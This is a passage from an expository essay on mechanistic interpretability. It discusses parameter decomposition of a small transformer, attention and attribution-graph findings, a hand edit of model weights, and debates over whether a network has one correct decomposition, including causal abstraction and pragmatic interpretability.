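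An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, inactive parts contribute small, unrelated errors like those in the example. An optimiser that could pick out all the positive errors would make every part look necessary. The researchers therefore make the search use the same settings for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. This favours faults that affect many texts over chance errors in a single text.

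VPD also discourages a single piece from doing several jobs. A rank-one piece may serve one purpose when v · x is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. If a piece is fully important at n positions in the text and unimportant elsewhere, the added penalty is proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n).

The penalty is about 9,967 for one piece that matters at 1,000 positions, and about 8,969 in total for two pieces that matter at 500 positions each. Splitting the piece therefore lowers the penalty if its two jobs rarely occur together.

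### A small model in ten thousand pieces

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text. They divided 24 of its matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Only about 10,000 of the subcomponents were in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had a causal importance above zero at each position in a text.

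To measure how much of the model these pieces captured, they ran it with different selections of pieces switched on. For each selection, they found the point in the original model's training when it predicted text equally well. The last column gives the computation used up to that point as a share of the training total.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
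| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths, with causal importance as the minimum | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with a causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each at a strength equal to its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with a causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

At a loss of 2.71, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and at 2.94, among 19. A few hundred pieces per position therefore preserve most but not all of the model's ability to predict text. Turning off every piece with zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together those pieces must contribute to the model's predictions.

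Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results with the 10% that OpenAI's dictionary recovered for one layer of GPT-4. VPD did about as well while replacing nearly the whole model. The comparison is rough, though, because a small model and GPT-4 may have used their training compute with very different efficiency.

The number of pieces in use also seems to depend less on how many the researcher makes available than it does with transcoders. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. By a slightly different count, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, and the quality of the reconstruction stayed about the same. Larger transcoders used nearly all their extra latents, many of them for feature splitting. The stable total is evidence against endless splitting, although two decompositions with the same number of pieces could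 still divide the weights differently.

### Attention spread over several heads

VPD divides attention blocks as easily as perceptrons, because both consist of weight matrices. In an attention block, the query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each position it may attend to into a key. A head gives a position a high score if the key there matches the query. With rank-one pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

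score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · z)

Here x is the vector at the current position and z is the vector at the other one. The outer brackets measure how strongly each piece responds to its own vector, and the middle one measures how well the two pieces match in a particular head. (In this model the match also depends on the distance between the positions.)

Each matrix contains the weights of all six heads, stacked in blocks of 128 rows. One piece therefore reads a single direction but can write to every head.

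Researchers who study whole heads often find one that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, a head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both of which matter at almost every position. The two pieces match strongly at short distances, in that head and in others. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads appear to carry largely different information forward from those tokens, though the evidence for this is weak.

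The same query piece also works with a different key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last such boundary in the text, over a short distance in some heads and a long one in others. Dividing the model by heads would split this operation into several parts and combine each part with the previous-token operation.

A more selective query piece in the second layer shows why activity and importance can differ. It responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seem". But it usually affects the output only after words like "it" or "there", because the only two key pieces that match it well respond to those words. Together, the query and key pieces crudely detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", though they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

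### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs of their subcomponents. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, once with all the others turned off and once with the others set to the combination they found that disrupted it most.

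| Pieces in the graph | Probability of "her" with the others off | Probability with the worst combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The graph with six pieces is easy to understand. Four of them detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the next position through attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, the six give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, so a reader could easily mistake them for the complete mechanism.

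The six pieces leave out the pathways that suppress other words. They work alone only because the pathways that favour those words, which are also part of the whole model, are switched off too. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers usually find them by switching everything else off. The 150 pieces are also incomplete, because the worst combination still lowers the probability.

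For "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding six pieces were less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the sentence about the princess with those six, the model predicted "his". Although the graphs were incomplete, they suggested the testable idea that the model may predict male pronouns unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

These graphs, like those made from transcoders, still don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. Their arrows show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular text, but not the function that connects them.

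### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece performs an understandable operation, we should be able to change that operation by editing the weights directly. To test this, the researchers chose a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that makes the model predict the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The piece distinguishes an emoticon's colon from other colons, so the edit should not put an "o" after colons in ordinary text.

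The researchers compared their edit with a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix, trained for the same purpose. An adapter trained on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed general text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures. The hand edit needed no such training, but finding the piece to edit had required decomposing the model first. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had pieces devoted to it, so the result does not show how often such edits would work.

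### How well the decomposition holds up

The most serious weakness appears when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. The next table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps in the search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
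| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Within 160 steps, the search finds a way to weaken supposedly unneeded pieces that makes the predictions far worse than this uniform guess. The decomposition therefore fails a strict version of its central requirement.

It is unclear how strict the test of removing pieces should be, because even a perfect decomposition of a network with superposition might fail it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard, that the decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. This is reasonable for editing, but it gives less support to the claim that the pieces are the network's own mechanisms, since a division can survive every likely edit and still depend on hidden cancellations. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better search methods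 to make future decompositions more robust.

VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends partly on how each was trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four perceptrons, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, by all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained both with matching objectives, this advantage disappeared. VPD still performed better when the test differed from the training objective, which is some evidence that it relies less on shortcuts.

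VPD's pieces were also not clearly easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder latents. The researchers asked a language model to pick the odd one out from several texts that activated a piece and one that did not. It did about as well on VPD's pieces as on ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. It did better on VPD's pieces than on latents from transcoders trained on the final output.

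The method also has no general measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix is simple, but a few of them can interact in complicated ways through a non-linear function. Reducing the number of weights a model needs for a text is therefore not the same as finding the shortest explanation of what it does with them.

### Units reconsidered, and networks with few connections

Transcoders and parameter decomposition are both based on the assumption that individual units are poor parts to divide a network into. Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, challenged this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025). They used gradients to find the units in a language model's perceptrons that mattered for particular tasks. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred units were enough to control the model's behaviour. When the model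 was given a city and had to work out its state and then that state's capital, small groups of units represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

This approach is practical because units need no extra training and reconstruct the perceptron's activations exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the work as a qualification to their own case against units. But a unit with a clear role in one task may have unrelated roles in others, so units can be polysemantic even if a short list of them is enough for each task. A small set of pieces can also control an output without accounting for everything that affects it, as with the six pieces behind "her".

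Another option is to train networks whose visible parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything the network did not need for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their units had a clear meaning.

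In Simon's terms, this makes a network more nearly decomposable by design, but a network with fewer non-zero weights is also less capable. Larger networks offered a better compromise between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also reported early attempts to explain an existing dense model by linking it to a sparse one. The objection to transcoders would apply here too, since the sparse model might match the dense one without computing in the same way.

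## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

When a researcher enlarges a dictionary, one latent may become three. A realist about decomposition believes that the network has a definite set of parts, so at least one of the two dictionaries must be wrong. A pluralist believes that a network can have several equally good divisions, so one latent may suit one purpose and three latents another. Which view researchers hold determines whether they treat this feature splitting as a fault to correct or a normal result of looking more closely.

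### The realist argument

A realist can argue from three premises:

1. Networks do well on new inputs because they reuse mechanisms instead of storing a separate answer for every input.
2. Reused mechanisms leave marks. Each input needs only some of them, and an account that names the mechanisms in use is shorter than one that lists every number.
3. A method that searches for parts with these marks will find the mechanisms.

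Bushnaq and colleagues come close to this argument when they call components that meet all their requirements "strong candidates" for a network's ground-truth mechanisms. They add that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Good performance on new inputs is evidence that a network reuses some mechanisms, but it doesn't show that everything the network does comes from reused parts. Networks often reuse mechanisms, as the recurrent networks trained on fifteen tasks reused motifs. But the network trained to reproduce the Picbreeder skull had a fractured representation, and a large model might handle new inputs well partly because it has separate solutions for very many cases.

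Reuse does not always lead to sparse use either. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the two pieces that direct attention to the previous token matter at almost every position. If a network used two operations on every input, nobody could separate them by checking which inputs need which operation. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, because otherwise nobody could divide it into separate functional units.

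Description length is a more general criterion. In their work on parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour, per input, over the training data. A good enough search will find the mechanisms under this definition, but the result depends on which inputs are chosen, what the description covers and how accurate it has to be.

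The number of features in the shortest description of a network can depend on how accurate the description must be. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for base64 text and a larger one has three, for three equally common variants. Stating which variant is present takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 extra bits, but the three latents leave a smaller error, so a precise description needs fewer bits to correct it. If that reduction is more than 1.6 bits, three latents give the shorter description. If the researcher tolerates errors as large as the differences between the variants, there is no reduction and one latent is better. Storing the extra directions also takes bits, but these are spread over all the texts.

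Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that the best length for a description depends on how accurate it has to be. They suggest replacing their nearly all-or-nothing causal importances with a continuous scale, so that one decomposition could describe the network at several levels, from short and rough to long and accurate.

Even with an agreed measure, searches can produce different decompositions, as they did for dictionaries trained from different seeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that individual latents vary between training runs, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

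Researchers using VPD must also choose how to group its rank-one pieces into whole mechanisms. The grouping method has a setting that balances the number of groups against their complexity, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. The method also groups only pieces that matter at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism whose two halves work at different positions, as they may when a model searches for an earlier token.

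### Mechanisms within mechanisms

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the correct one. One mechanistic account can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains how the neuron fires through the opening and closing of channels in its membrane. The account with smaller parts is no more real than the other.

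Williams and colleagues argue that the most important level depends largely on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors a unique real structure. By this standard, feature splitting need not be a problem.

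Divisions can also differ because they leave out different things. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares simplifying a network to shortening a book, which can be done by keeping one chapter exactly or by summarizing the whole text roughly. If a network computes f, a researcher can explain f(x) in full for a few inputs x, or explain only some general property q(f(x)) for every input. A detailed circuit for one kind of sentence is like a chapter. The statement that an image network detects curves first and combines them into objects later is like a summary. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, and examining a few units closely can test the summary.

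A realist can accept all this and reply that having several good levels does not make every division good. Transistors, logic gates and adders are all real parts of the microprocessor, but "Donkey Kong transistors" are not a part at any level. Experiments can also settle how many parts a given level has. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in both halves of the motor cortex predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The results supported two coupled modules, either of which could keep the plan and restore it in the other, over a single store or two independent ones.

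Pluralists have no reason to deny this. Although researchers choose which questions to ask, the network's responses to experiments limit which divisions meet pluralists' own standards of prediction and intervention. But pluralists hold that more than one division may pass these tests. The remaining disagreement is about whether two divisions at the same level of detail and for the same purpose can pass every test and still contradict each other.

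### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for incompatible explanations of the same network. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that the data and the assumptions determine uniquely.

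They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They then imitated the two main strategies in the field. One finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets the circuit's units. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would.

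| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Correct answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | Every unit's activations fit its gate | 45,543 |
| Placements of two chosen algorithms | Swapping activations always has the predicted effect | 159 |

A smaller network shows how one unit can have two interpretations. Let A and B be 0 or 1, and let

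h₁ = A + B, h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₂ is true only when both inputs are. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true" for h₁, that unit computes OR, and the network computes "A or B, but not both" in two steps. If we count only 1 as "true", h₁ already computes the final answer. Both interpretations fit every activation in the table.

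An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. With both inputs at 1, setting h₂ to 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, which we can count as true. The OR interpretation predicts this change, whereas the other predicts that the output will stay false. Interventions are therefore a stricter test than matching activations. But both of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried passed the intervention test, and in more than one place in the network they trained.

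As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

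Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, for instance because one includes a unit that has no effect. The test for circuits is also weak because it removes everything outside the circuit, which is why six pieces of a language model could appear to explain the word "her". The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they passed intervention tests and Méloux and colleagues excluded redundant versions.

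It is less clear how far the result applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of its last few layers. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable? (2026)* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

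Separately trained networks can differ too. *Same behavior, different mechanism (2026)* trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence had contained an odd number of ones so far. All were 100% accurate. It then looked in each network for the smallest set of units whose values, when swapped between inputs, carried the answer with them more than 90% of the time. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore does not determine the size of the circuit, though this does not show that any one network has several correct decompositions. The size also depends on the threshold, and could change during training while accuracy stayed the same.

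Méloux and colleagues discuss several remedies. Choosing the sparsest explanation is too simple, because it would arbitrarily reject an entirely different explanation with one more node, and in their experiments it still left more than one explanation. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out by showing that it has no effect. The requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination is a rule of this kind. Researchers could also combine several criteria.

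It may still be impossible to find a unique decomposition. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of a network could differ in the same way.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The strategy that starts with an algorithm depends on the idea of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Suppose that a network receives four items and has to decide whether the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. To test whether it first works out if x₁ = x₂, a researcher can proceed as follows:

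1. Call the result of that comparison v, and choose a reversible map φ that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates. Reserve some of the coordinates for v.
2. Run the network on two inputs. Copy the reserved coordinates from the second into the state for the first.
3. Turn the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it gives the answer that the algorithm gives when v takes its value from the second input.

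Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right answer. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, v must have its own units. If φ is a rotation, v needs only its own directions, like a and b in the two-unit network.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* points out that a network and an algorithm can match exactly under interventions even when it is unclear where the network represents each variable. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own block of the network's state, and the blocks don't overlap.

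Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can, even if the list never ends.
- Every input produces a different state in every layer.
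- Every layer has states that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

This is possible, roughly, because the new coordinates can hold the value of v separately from a complete record of the input. Swapping in a different value of v then creates a combination that no real input produces. We are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends that combination, so we pick an unused state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. If the swap leaves v unchanged, the network gives its normal answer, which is correct because the network solves the task. Every swap therefore succeeds, but only because we built the algorithm's answers into φ.

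The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if we may match an object's physical states to a program's states however we like, even a rock or a wall runs the program.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, including on networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network had to complete a sentence in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task. Yet a non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. A linear map gave an almost perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

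Causal abstraction can still be useful despite these results. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one remedy, although their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

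Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. This has some support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* reported no known case of a pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Some variables, such as the count of characters in a line, need several dimensions, but a linear map can still isolate them.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. *Parasite Features (2026)* found that rotations were too limited for some tasks, but that a more flexible class of linear maps could link causally unrelated features. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

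Joshi and colleagues propose a more modest goal: researchers should state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart, rather than claim to have found the one true explanation. With the available experiments, researchers can identify a group of equivalent explanations. Further experiments may divide that group, just as a magnet distinguishes a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same.

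This allows a realism limited to what the equivalent explanations have in common. For example, in two-layer linear networks with the smallest weights, a realist can hold that the task determines the similarities between hidden activations without holding that it determines each unit's role.

### Criteria that pull in different directions

Researchers who cannot check a decomposition against a known design have to rely on other criteria. Each criterion rules out some bad decompositions, but not all.

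| Criterion | What a good division should do | How a poor one can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Reproduce the network's behaviour, including under intervention | A very flexible map supplies the answers |
| Sparsity | Explain each input with few parts | One latent absorbs two features |
| Description length | Give a short account overall | The account tolerates large errors |
| Stability | Give the same parts for different seeds or samples | The parts are the original units, which never change |
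| Success at a task | Help people do something useful | The parts work only in the cases tested |

In networks with superposition, an account of the computation cannot be both fully faithful and short. To withstand every removal of seemingly inactive parts, it would have to include nearly all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these parts are somewhat involved in the computation, so a short account that omits them is only mostly faithful. They accept this loss because the omitted parts matter only in extremely rare cases. How rare those cases must be depends on what the account is for, which brings a pluralist consideration into a realist project.

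Two criteria for a good circuit also favour parts of different sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* proposes that a circuit should be consistent, meaning that different inputs for the same task give the same circuit, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks give different ones. Circuits made from individual neurons were specific but not consistent, while those made from whole components were consistent but contained largely the same multi-layer perceptrons whatever the task. Choosing parts for consistency alone would therefore favour whole components, which reveal little about any particular task.

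*Certified Circuits (2026)* notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit, and offers stability guarantees as a remedy. Hu and colleagues suggest using instability as a clue to the right level of explanation. In some language models, the algorithm stays fairly constant during training while the components that carry it out change, so the algorithm is a better candidate for the explanation than any particular set of components. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and checking whether larger or smaller parts explain the behaviour better.

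### Judging methods by their use

In 2025 some researchers turned away from the search for a complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. It also allows for exploration out of curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the findings with a proxy task.

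Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also led the study of modular addition, one of the most complete pieces of reverse engineering in the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he presents the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models. An introduction to his interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, describes a correspondingly limited hope that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

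For this purpose, it does not matter whether a network has one correct decomposition. Proxy tasks also test a method in a way that attractive labels do not, because the method has to do better than simpler alternatives. This test can be hard to pass. For example, a well-trained adapter outperformed the hand edit to the emoticon piece.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such comparisons gradually displace understanding. Work on a network's internals takes extra effort, and if it has to compete with methods that ignore the internals, researchers will keep whatever improves the score instead of whatever explains the model. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made the related objection that people can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. These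 objections apply mainly to a field that does only pragmatic work, and the Google DeepMind team asked only for more researchers to take its approach, not all of them.

Joshi and colleagues raise a more technical objection about what success on a proxy task shows. For example, an intervention might make a language model refuse harmful requests. Success on the tested prompts does not show that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. They do not reject practical tests, but they want researchers to state the assumptions under which success should carry over to new situations.

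A dispute that Méloux and colleagues describe shows when the difference matters. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that some interventions change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, which the model does not normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model. This is a good defence if someone plans to control the model with the same intervention, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the unaltered model reaches its answers, because the dormant pathway plays no part in them.
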